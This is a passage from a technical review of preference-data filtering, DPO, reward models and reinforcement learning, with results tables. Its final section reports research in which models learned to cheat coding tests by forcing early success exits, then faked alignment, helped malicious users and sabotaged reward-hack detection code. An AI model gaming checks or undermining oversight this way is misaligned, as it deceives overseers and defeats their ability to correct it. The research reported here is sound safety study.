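Gao and colleagues think a correct preference pair can still harm a model that isn't capable enough to learn from it. They tested Selective DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares the model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Training on the easier half of UltraFeedback gave win rates of 28.9% for Mistral 7B and 25.3% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 12.5% and 15.5% for standard DPO. The reported "9–16%" improvement is in percentage points.

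Part of this gain comes from longer answers, as the researchers acknowledge. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers, rose by 12.0 and 6.7 points. The researchers also took the DPO baselines from an earlier paper, so different training settings could explain some of the gap. In their own runs with matched settings, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models, which is still a large effect.

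To test whether the hard pairs were just mislabelled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40%, and performance didn't recover. But flipping a whole group only helps if more than half its labels are wrong, because it makes the correct labels wrong. The test also used a small, high-quality dataset, which probably contained few errors. A fairer test flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that contradicted a reward model's scores, and it raised the win rate by less than a point. Even so, PrefCleanBench shows that flipping can fail on pairs that are well worth removing.

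Comparing model sizes provides better evidence. On the same small dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The same labels are wrong at either size, so the increase favours the capacity explanation, although noise may also affect larger models less.

Deng and colleagues measure nearly the same thing as Gao and colleagues, although they seem to disagree. Gao and colleagues' loss on an unseen pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is $\beta$ times the implicit margin. This loss falls as the margin rises, so ranking pairs by loss is equivalent to ranking them by implicit margin, except that the two teams compute the margin with different models. The pairs that Gao and colleagues call hard are those that Deng and colleagues describe as having a low or negative margin.

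Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs from different parts of this ranking. These are its win rates, as judged by GPT-4:

| Implicit margin of the pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Most negative | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |

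The most negative pairs were very harmful. Training loss fell as fast on negative-margin pairs as on positive-margin ones, so the model apparently learned the wrong preference quite easily. Loss stayed high only on pairs with margins near zero, and training on those gave slightly worse results than training on random pairs. Gao and colleagues' hard half therefore probably contains both contradictory pairs, which teach the wrong preference, and ambiguous pairs, which teach very little. The contradictory pairs are worth removing at any model size, but a larger model might learn something from the ambiguous ones.

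Easy pairs also aren't always good ones. On the summaries, selecting pairs by implicit margin alone gave 30.75%, well below random selection, while combining the two margins in BeeS gave 83.25%.

Some earlier researchers argued that hard pairs help, but by "hard" they meant pairs whose answers are very similar. Deng and colleagues tested a version of this idea on AlpacaEval 2, where selecting similar pairs beat random selection in three of four settings and BeeS beat both in all four. Much of this dispute comes from using "hardness" for three different properties: similarity between answers, difficulty of the prompt and loss on an unseen pair.

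### The quality of the chosen answer

Both teams select on the difference between two answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen answer matters much more than the difference. If chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, they derive that DPO's best solution is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

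An answer becomes more likely if it appears more often among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. When the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the solution is exactly $\pi_w$, so the model just imitates the chosen answers.

To test this, they gave each UltraFeedback prompt five answers of different quality, as scored by a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.5%. Pairing the best with the second best lowered this only to 33.6%, even though those two answers were much closer in quality. Pairing the second worst with the worst gave 25.8%. These are averages of three runs.

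In another experiment, improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap between chosen and rejected answers about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

This suggests another explanation for the success of margin-based filters. A pair with a large margin tends to have a good chosen answer, and the quality of that answer may account for most of the improvement. Deng and colleagues didn't hold the quality of chosen answers constant, so their results can't rule this out. An easy test would be to select the same number of pairs by the chosen answer's score alone.

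The finding also makes filtering preference pairs less distinct from filtering SFT data. Pan and colleagues compared continued SFT on the best answers with a version of DPO that paired those answers with rejected ones from the current model. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 35.8% for continued SFT and 37.6% for DPO. If DPO gains this much from imitation, a developer who has already selected excellent SFT answers may gain less from selecting excellent chosen answers. None of these studies tested each filter alone and both together.

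### Combining filters with the model's own answers

Developers often replace a fixed dataset with on-policy data, meaning answers recently generated by the model being trained. Iterative DPO does this in rounds. The model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model selects a preferred and a rejected answer, and the next round of DPO trains the model on these new pairs.

Pan and colleagues provide a small four-way comparison. They varied the quality of the chosen answers and also whether some of the rejected answers came from the model itself:

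| Chosen answers | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy data |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quality | 25.8% | 27.7% |
| Higher quality | 34.5% | 39.4% |

On-policy data raises the score by 1.9 points with the weaker answers and 4.9 with the stronger ones (higher is better), an interaction of 3.0 points. The gains therefore reinforce each other, and they also do so when measured as ratios or in log-odds. However, on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are truthful, on-policy data lowered the score from 58.6 to 56.7 with the stronger answers and left it almost unchanged with the weaker ones. The reinforcement may therefore be specific to conversation.

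On-policy data can also do harm. In a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, gave three models one or two rounds of DPO, using either fixed answers from UltraFeedback or the model's own. The same reward model labelled both kinds of data. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
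|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then fixed | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 Instruct, which its developer had already trained extensively as an assistant, gained most from training on its own answers at every step. Zephyr, which had only had SFT, needed to train on fixed data first. Training on its own answers then raised its win rate by 12.5 points, compared with 5.6 points when it started with them. Phi-2, the smallest model, got worse when trained on its own answers unless it had already trained on them once.

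Sun and colleagues divide preference training into an early stage, when a model needs varied answers, and a later one, when it needs good answers. The boundary depends on whether the fixed data or the model's own output better represents the answers people prefer. Picking the best of a weak model's answers can't supply a good answer that the model never writes. On this account, removing varied pairs from the fixed data could do the most harm to the models that depend on it.

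Deng and colleagues added BeeS to three rounds of iterative DPO, keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 new pairs in each round. Their earlier tests applied BeeS to a fixed dataset, so it's possible to compare the filter's gain in the two settings:

| Model and data | Length-controlled, all / filtered | Raw win rate, all / filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Base, fixed | 17.3% / 19.5% | 15.3% / 19.1% |
| Llama 3 Base, iterative | 29.0% / 32.3% | 30.9% / 33.9% |
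| Llama 3 Instruct, fixed | 28.6% / 30.0% | 26.5% / 30.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, iterative | 44.5% / 48.5% | 53.1% / 55.0% |

The filter raises the length-controlled win rate more with iterative DPO than without it (3.3 points against 2.2 for the base model, and 4.0 against 1.4 for the other), so on this measure the two methods reinforce each other. They overlap on the raw win rate, where the filter adds less with iterative DPO (3.1 points against 3.8, and 1.9 against 3.9). On both measures, each method still helps when the other is present. The disagreement between the measures is probably too small to interpret, since a win rate on 805 questions has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. The filter also kept 10% of the fixed data but 25% of the new pairs, which makes the comparison less direct. The paper's introduction swaps the last model's two win rates.

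### When more filtering begins to hurt

Yeh and Li tested removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs, using two filtering rules on four datasets. They conclude that removing 20% to 30% works best, which is close to the estimated share of noisy labels in Anthropic-HH. Their results only partly support this range, which gave the best win-or-tie rate in five of the eight cases but the best average reward in only three. In four cases, removing 10% gave the best average reward. For the reward gap rule on UltraFeedback, every removal rate gave a lower average reward than no filtering.

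Other studies found very different optimal removal rates. Selective DPO removed half of UltraFeedback, while BeeS removed 90% and still outperformed training on the full dataset. With $\beta$ lowered from 0.1 to 0.01, Deng and colleagues needed only 3,000 pairs to match a dataset twenty times as large. A pair's influence on training is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is its implicit margin. At a margin of 50, this factor is under 0.01 when $\beta = 0.1$ and about 0.38 when $\beta = 0.01$, so each pair keeps influencing training for much longer at the lower value. A removal rate that works with one training recipe may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

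Training on fewer pairs sometimes helps even when they are chosen at random. On the Reddit summaries, 2,000 random pairs gave a win rate of 46.50%, compared with 36.75% for the full dataset. Without the random baseline, this gain would have been attributed to filtering. On AlpacaEval 2, however, a random 10% did worse than the full dataset in all four settings, so BeeS must have done better there because of the pairs it selected.

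In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the scores matched the recorded preference for only 70% to 80% of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the labels on the other 20% to 30% are not all necessarily wrong. Strict filters can also remove whole kinds of task.

The researchers combined the five datasets and kept pairs with a good prompt, a preference label that matched the reward model's ranking, and a high-scoring chosen answer. Training on the resulting 170,000 pairs gave a slightly higher average score over 14 benchmarks than training on TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. But a Llama model trained on the filtered pairs fell from 80.4% to 79.4% on instruction following and from 67.2% to 65.6% on a coding test. The filter had cut the share of information-seeking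 prompts from 48.6% to 28.5%, and of reasoning prompts from 19.0% to 5.8%.

Relaxing the filter to restore these tasks brought the total to 190,000 pairs, still 30% fewer than TuluDPO. The Llama model then scored 81.1% and 69.1% on the two tests, better than with TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues credit much of the last improvement to 3,000 added instruction-following pairs. However, their breakdown by source implies that this step added about 12,000 pairs from TuluDPO and removed about 9,000 from UltraFeedback, so more pairs changed than the 3,000 they cite. The final mixture also draws on several datasets, so it is an imperfect test of filtering.

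Pan and colleagues' theory points to the same danger. In their idealised analysis, DPO can't make a good answer more likely if the answer never appears in the data. Real models can generalise from similar answers, but a filter that removes most of the examples on a subject leaves them fewer to learn from. Refusals could disappear this way unnoticed. Djuhera and colleagues rated 95% to 98% of the pairs in each dataset as safe, and they left safety out of their selection rules because it had little bearing on benchmark scores. None of their 14 benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

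## Cleaner preference data, reward models and reinforcement learning

In RLHF, unlike DPO, preference pairs affect the assistant through a separate reward model. For cleaner pairs to help, they must make the reward model more accurate, and that reward model must then produce a better assistant. Reinforcement learning can also create problems that no filter on the pairs would have prevented.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

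A reward model's accuracy is usually measured as the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to raise accuracy by cleaning a collection of 40 million public preference pairs. They trained their final reward models on 26 million of them.

The cleaning began with eight rounds that covered about a million pairs. Human annotators checked some pairs, using search engines and running code where that helped. Language models labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples in their prompts. After each round, the researchers trained a reward model, identified the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and chose new pairs like them for the next round. Reward models then sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs.

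These are average scores on reward-model benchmarks from an early version of the dataset:

| Treatment of suspect pairs | Before the first round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Removed | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Removed or relabelled | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Removed, with no human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Removed or relabelled, with no human labels | 70.5 | 74.5 |

Removing suspect pairs added 1.0 point before the first round and 6.8 points after the eighth. Higher scores are better, so this interaction of 5.8 points means that cleaning and extra data reinforce each other. Extra data did little without cleaning. Even when the researchers later added 12 million uncleaned pairs, the reward model did not beat one trained on the small starting set. They don't report variation between training runs, but reward models trained on three similar subsets of the data scored within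 0.6 points of each other, so the interaction is unlikely to be noise.

Relabelling helped here, whereas flipping labels improved only 3 of 20 cases in PrefCleanBench. The difference is probably due to how often the flips were correct. In a later check, people agreed with 92% of the flips selected using the two reward models from the human-guided rounds, but only 60% of those selected using two older public reward models.

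Most of the benefit depended on careful human work. In a test on one round, annotators with guidelines and outside tools raised the score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers. Filtering by language models alone added about 0.1 points.

Part of an accuracy gain on one benchmark can also fail to carry over to another. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 public reward models and found that as scores on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer tests didn't consistently improve.

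### From a reward model to a better assistant

Liu, Zeng and colleagues then used four reward models to train two language models with reinforcement learning. The last two columns average four tests of conversational quality:

| Reward model | Average accuracy score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older, 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
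| New, 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Assistants trained with more accurate reward models did better in every comparison. Replacing the older 8B reward model with the new one raised reward-model accuracy by 16.7 points, Llama's score by 9.3 and Qwen's by 6.4. Accuracy and assistant scores are on different scales, so these figures can't show what fraction of the accuracy gain carried over to the assistants. They also don't isolate the effect of cleaning, because the new reward models were trained on far more data. To isolate it, the researchers would have had to train an assistant with a reward model fitted to uncleaned pairs from the same collection.

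Training with the older 8B reward model left Llama slightly worse than SFT alone did but improved Qwen by 5.9 points. A reward model's value therefore seems to depend on which model it trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen.

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. For a single prompt, the direction in which training pushes the model is

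$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the model's answers. If those answers all score nearly the same, every term is tiny and the model barely changes, even when the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the variance of the rewards raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

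They tested the theory on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained several reward models on different mixes of the language model's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They also made one with a perfect ranking but artificially compressed scores. All the rewards were on a common scale:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
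|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with the perfect ranking raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. It had the strongest correlation, 0.94, with an average of the two.

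The negative correlation comes partly from including an artificial reward model, and Razin and colleagues say it needn't hold in general. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs. With the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

The two accuracy columns may be the most useful part for a developer who cleans preference pairs. The reward model trained on UltraFeedback answers had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback but was close to chance on the answers it would have to score in use. Cleaning a fixed dataset could therefore raise accuracy on similar answers but do little for reinforcement learning if the model being trained produces different kinds of answers.

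Cleaning could also increase the variance of rewards, since random label flips shrink the difference between two answers' scores. But developers often rescale rewards, which would undo the shrinkage if it were uniform. Any lasting benefit would have to come from giving different scores to answers that the noisy reward model scored about the same.

How much accuracy matters also depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, so only the ranking matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its tests predicts best-of-n results well. For RLHF, it describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and advises developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

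### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want. In over-optimisation, training pushes so hard for a high score that the language model starts to exploit the reward model's errors, and the true quality of its answers can fall while the score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, of which they kept 10% for testing, and they trained smaller reward models on the rest. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward followed

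$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, so $d$ is a kind of distance. The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the errors reduce it as $d$ grows. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a reward of $a^2/4b$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

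Suppose that $a$ is 1 and that cleaning the preference pairs lowers $b$ from 0.10 to 0.08. These are invented numbers:

| Distance $d$ | True reward, uncleaned | True reward, cleaned | Gain from cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 2.88 | 1.28 |

The gain from cleaning is $0.02\,d^2$, so it is small for a lightly optimised model and much larger for a heavily optimised one. Increasing $d$ from 2 to 5 adds 0.90 without cleaning and 1.32 with it, an interaction of 0.42. Cleaning and optimisation therefore reinforce each other until the uncleaned model peaks at $d = 5$. Beyond that point the gap keeps widening, but further optimisation harms the uncleaned model, and beyond $d = 6.25$ it harms the cleaned model too. A developer who stopped each model at its own peak would get 2.50 without cleaning and 3.13 with it, a gain of about 0.63.

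Best-of-n sampling can't get that far in practice. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching $d = 2$ takes about 150 samples per prompt, 60,000 samples reach only $d = 3.2$, and $d = 5$ would take roughly 200 billion. At $d = 3.2$, cleaning raises the true reward by about 0.2. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model, but its true reward followed a different curve, $d\,(a - b\log d)$. Lowering $b$ there raises the true reward by an amount proportional to $d\log d$, which still grows with $d$ but more slowly than the gain under best-of-n.

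The example's weak point is its assumption that cleaning lowers $b$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the size of the reward model and the number of preference pairs, but their labels contained no random errors. More pairs gave higher true rewards and less over-optimisation. Cleaner pairs may well have the same effect, but a strict filter also leaves fewer pairs, and the reward models in their study learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000.

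Noise might also lower $a$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest that $a$ reflects how much of the optimisation goes into selecting answers scored too highly by chance instead of good answers. If cleaning the data also raises $a$, it helps at short distances too, and the reinforcement makes up a smaller part of the total gain.

### What later work adds to the formula

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that depends on both the distance and the data:

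$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is below $\log(pM)$, the limit rises in proportion to $d$, which matches the early part of the older curve. Above that point, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gain.

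They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model with error-free labels. The same form still explained 95% after they added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, although $\log M$ fit equally well there.

This growth is very slow, which favours filtering. If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, halving a set of 300,000 comparisons would lower it by less than 3%, and even a modest improvement in the remaining labels could make up for that. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and an idealised stand-in for RLHF, so they don't test what happens when a developer updates the language model's weights.

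DPO also over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 are used in place of the true reward. Correcting for the preference for long answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias from the training signal may not be enough to prevent over-optimisation.

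The results on reward variance are consistent with the formula, even though less accurate reward models sometimes trained better assistants. The formula describes the reward at a given distance, and variance affects how quickly training covers that distance. Razin and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models typically needed less KL divergence to reach the same true reward, as one would expect from the formula.

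RLHF's penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't seem to replace data cleaning either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The model stayed closer to the reference model but on the same curve of gold-standard reward against distance, whereas cleaner data should give a better curve. They warn that their finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

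### Using one reward model twice

A common recipe is to sample several answers to each prompt from the language model, use the ones that a reward model scores highest for SFT, and then run RLHF with the same reward model. This combines data filtering with preference training, but both stages use the same information.

The closed-form solution for RLHF shows why their gains may overlap. Suppose that the first stage roughly multiplies the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta_1)$. The second stage starts from the result and multiplies by $\exp(r/\beta_2)$:

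$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

The final model is the same as if the developer had run RLHF once with a weaker penalty. If the rewards are normally distributed, the distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ also add up exactly. Putting their sum into the best-of-n curve gives

$$R(d_1+d_2) = R(d_1) + R(d_2) - 2b\,d_1 d_2$$

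With $a = 1$, $b = 0.10$ and a distance of 2 for each stage, either stage alone gains 1.6. The two together gain 2.4, which is 0.80 less than the sum of their separate gains. Cleaning that lowers $b$ to 0.08 would shrink this overlap to 0.64, because part of it comes from both stages exploiting the same errors. The stages should overlap less with a second reward model that made different errors.

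The Skywork experiments illustrate a related limit, which is that a reward model has little new to learn from training data it selects itself. When a reward model and language models filtered the pairs without any human labels, the next reward model's score levelled off at around 74, compared with 79 when humans guided the filtering.

### Open recipes, stage by stage

Several developers publish test scores after each stage of post-training. In most cases each stage builds on the previous ones, so the scores can't show what a stage would have done without them, but they do show whether safety and capability rise and fall together.

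*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), an early comparison, treated DPO and reinforcement learning as alternatives. It trained models on the same preference data with either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. PPO did better on average. It scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning, 2.9 higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

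Later recipes use the methods in sequence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives scores for four sizes of OLMo 2. The published average includes the safety score, so this table separates the two:

| Model size | Nine other tests, SFT / DPO | Safety, SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 30.7 / 35.1 | 93.2 / 89.9 |
| 7B | 46.6 / 51.7 | 94.6 / 93.7 |
| 13B | 52.4 / 58.9 | 94.3 / 90.3 |
| 32B | 58.1 / 66.2 | 93.8 / 91.9 |

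DPO raised scores on the other tests by 4 to 8 points at every size and lowered safety scores by 1 to 4. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), an earlier recipe from the same institute, showed the same pattern. Its 8B model's average rose from 60.4 after SFT to 64.4 after DPO and 64.8 after reinforcement learning, while its safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 and then 85.5.

For OLMo 3, there is an outside check. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sent harmful requests from two test sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, to the 7B models saved after each stage. One branch, Instruct, answers directly, and the other, Think, reasons at length first. These are the shares of final answers that a judge model marked as unsafe:

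| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench / AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench / AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% / 35.4% | 39.0% / 35.4% |
| SFT | 3.0% / 4.8% | 8.9% / 13.8% |
| DPO | 5.3% / 8.9% | 12.2% / 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% / 9.8% | 7.6% / 15.3% |

Nearly all of the safety gain was present by the end of SFT. DPO then made both branches less safe on both test sets. The rise from 4.8% to 8.9% is about four standard errors on 1,200 prompts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and scoring with SORRY-Bench's own judge model also showed increases. Reinforcement learning reversed part of the safety loss in three of the four columns.

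This is plausibly because the preference data mainly rewarded helpfulness. UltraFeedback did too, and it lowered refusal rates in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. But the check on OLMo 3 didn't count refusals of harmless requests, so some of the apparent loss of safety could be a side effect of correcting a model that refused too much.

Latif and colleagues also tested applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which had an unsafe rate of 39.0% on SORRY-Bench. The rate was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% after general tasks. The effect of reinforcement learning on safety therefore seems to depend heavily on what it rewards, though the training data also differed and may explain part of the range.

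*Olmo 3* (2025) comes close to a full four-way test on capability, because it applies reinforcement learning both to the SFT model and to the model with SFT and DPO. Reinforcement learning improved both models, and starting from the DPO model gave consistently better results. On tests that were hard to improve further after DPO, such as the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, reinforcement learning brought the SFT model close to the DPO model's level. The gains from DPO and reinforcement learning therefore seem to overlap on such tests, while DPO still adds to the gains on other tests.

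*Olmo 3* also complicates the argument that DPO mostly imitates the chosen answers. Continued SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered every score, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised performance. The comparison with the rejected answers must have mattered, perhaps because the SFT model already wrote answers about as good as the chosen ones.

More training at an earlier stage can also reduce the gain from reinforcement learning. *From SFT to RL* (2026) varied the amount of SFT when training models to find security flaws in code. Reinforcement learning worked much worse without any SFT. But as the number of passes over the SFT data increased, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank and then turned negative, apparently because the model had stopped trying varied answers. Preference optimisation, by contrast, kept improving with stronger SFT. One task is limited evidence, but it suggests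 that whether two stages reinforce each other or conflict can depend on how long the first one runs.

Repeating reinforcement learning also has limits. *Limite 1B* (2026), a small model, improved only modestly in a second round before training became unstable. Its training then switched to two short stages of SFT on selected data, followed by a third round of reinforcement learning.

### Filtering prompts in reinforcement learning

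Many recent recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of $G$ answers, each gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm calculates an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If seven of eight answers succeed with a reward of 1 and the eighth fails with 0, the successes have an advantage of about 0.38 and the failure has −2.65. In the extreme case of low reward variance, all eight succeed or all eight fail. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. (In practice, developers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

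Developers therefore often drop prompts that the starting model always solves or never solves. This saves computing time and concentrates each training step on prompts the model can learn from. Unlike filters on web text or preference pairs, this filter has to match the model's current abilities, so a good set of prompts for one model may be useless for another.

A successful filter earlier in training can reduce the training signal available to reinforcement learning. If a model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time, eight independent samples all get the same reward in about 6% of groups. If filtered pretraining has cut compliance to 3%, this happens in 78% of groups. The developer would need more than four times as many such prompts to get the same number of useful groups, in which rewards differ. Like Reflection's equation, this suggests that the gains from filtering and reinforcement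 learning would overlap unless the developer found harder prompts.

The choice of filter may not matter much. *Olmo 3* trained its SFT model on two sets of prompts, one filtered using the SFT model's results and the other using the DPO model's. The outcomes were similar, so training the SFT model on prompts that only the DPO model could reliably solve apparently added little.

In safety training, prompts that always fail are a bigger concern. If a model answers a request harmfully every time, GRPO gets no signal from it, and a filter designed for efficiency would remove it, even though those answers most need fixing. Latif and colleagues tried to create a signal by adding a system prompt about refusing harmful requests during training, then removing it for the final test. With this prompt and an optimiser that tries random changes to the weights, the unsafe rate of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning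 model fell from 15.4% to 9.9%.

The same judge model scored the answers in training and in the test, so the result may partly reflect the model learning that judge's errors. A GRPO run with the same system prompt reached the highest training reward of any method but showed no improvement once the researchers removed the prompt. This shows that training reward can rise without producing a safer model, though GRPO itself may not be the cause, because the run also used different training requests.

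### Misalignment from reward hacking

A prompt filter also can't distinguish an honest success from a cheat. Suppose a coding task rewards any program that passes its tests, and the model sometimes makes the test software report a pass without solving the problem. The group of responses then contains both high and low rewards, so the filter keeps the prompt and training makes the cheat more common. This can happen even if the pairs used for earlier preference training were perfectly clean.

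In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either with synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning that were open to those cheats. One cheat was to make the program exit early with a code that the test software treated as success.

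The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also misbehaved in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agent tasks, where it worked with tools. Testing only in conversation would therefore have overestimated the gain from preference training. More varied safety prompts worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

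A third remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. This result suggests that the harm comes less from the cheating itself than from what the model learns about its own character by doing something it classifies as wrong.

*Alignment Pretraining* raises the concern that filtering out text about reward hacking could backfire. The success of inoculation prompting lends this some support, since it shows that context can change how far the misbehaviour spreads. Researchers could test this directly by giving models trained with and without such a filter the same exploitable tasks, and then the same safety training.
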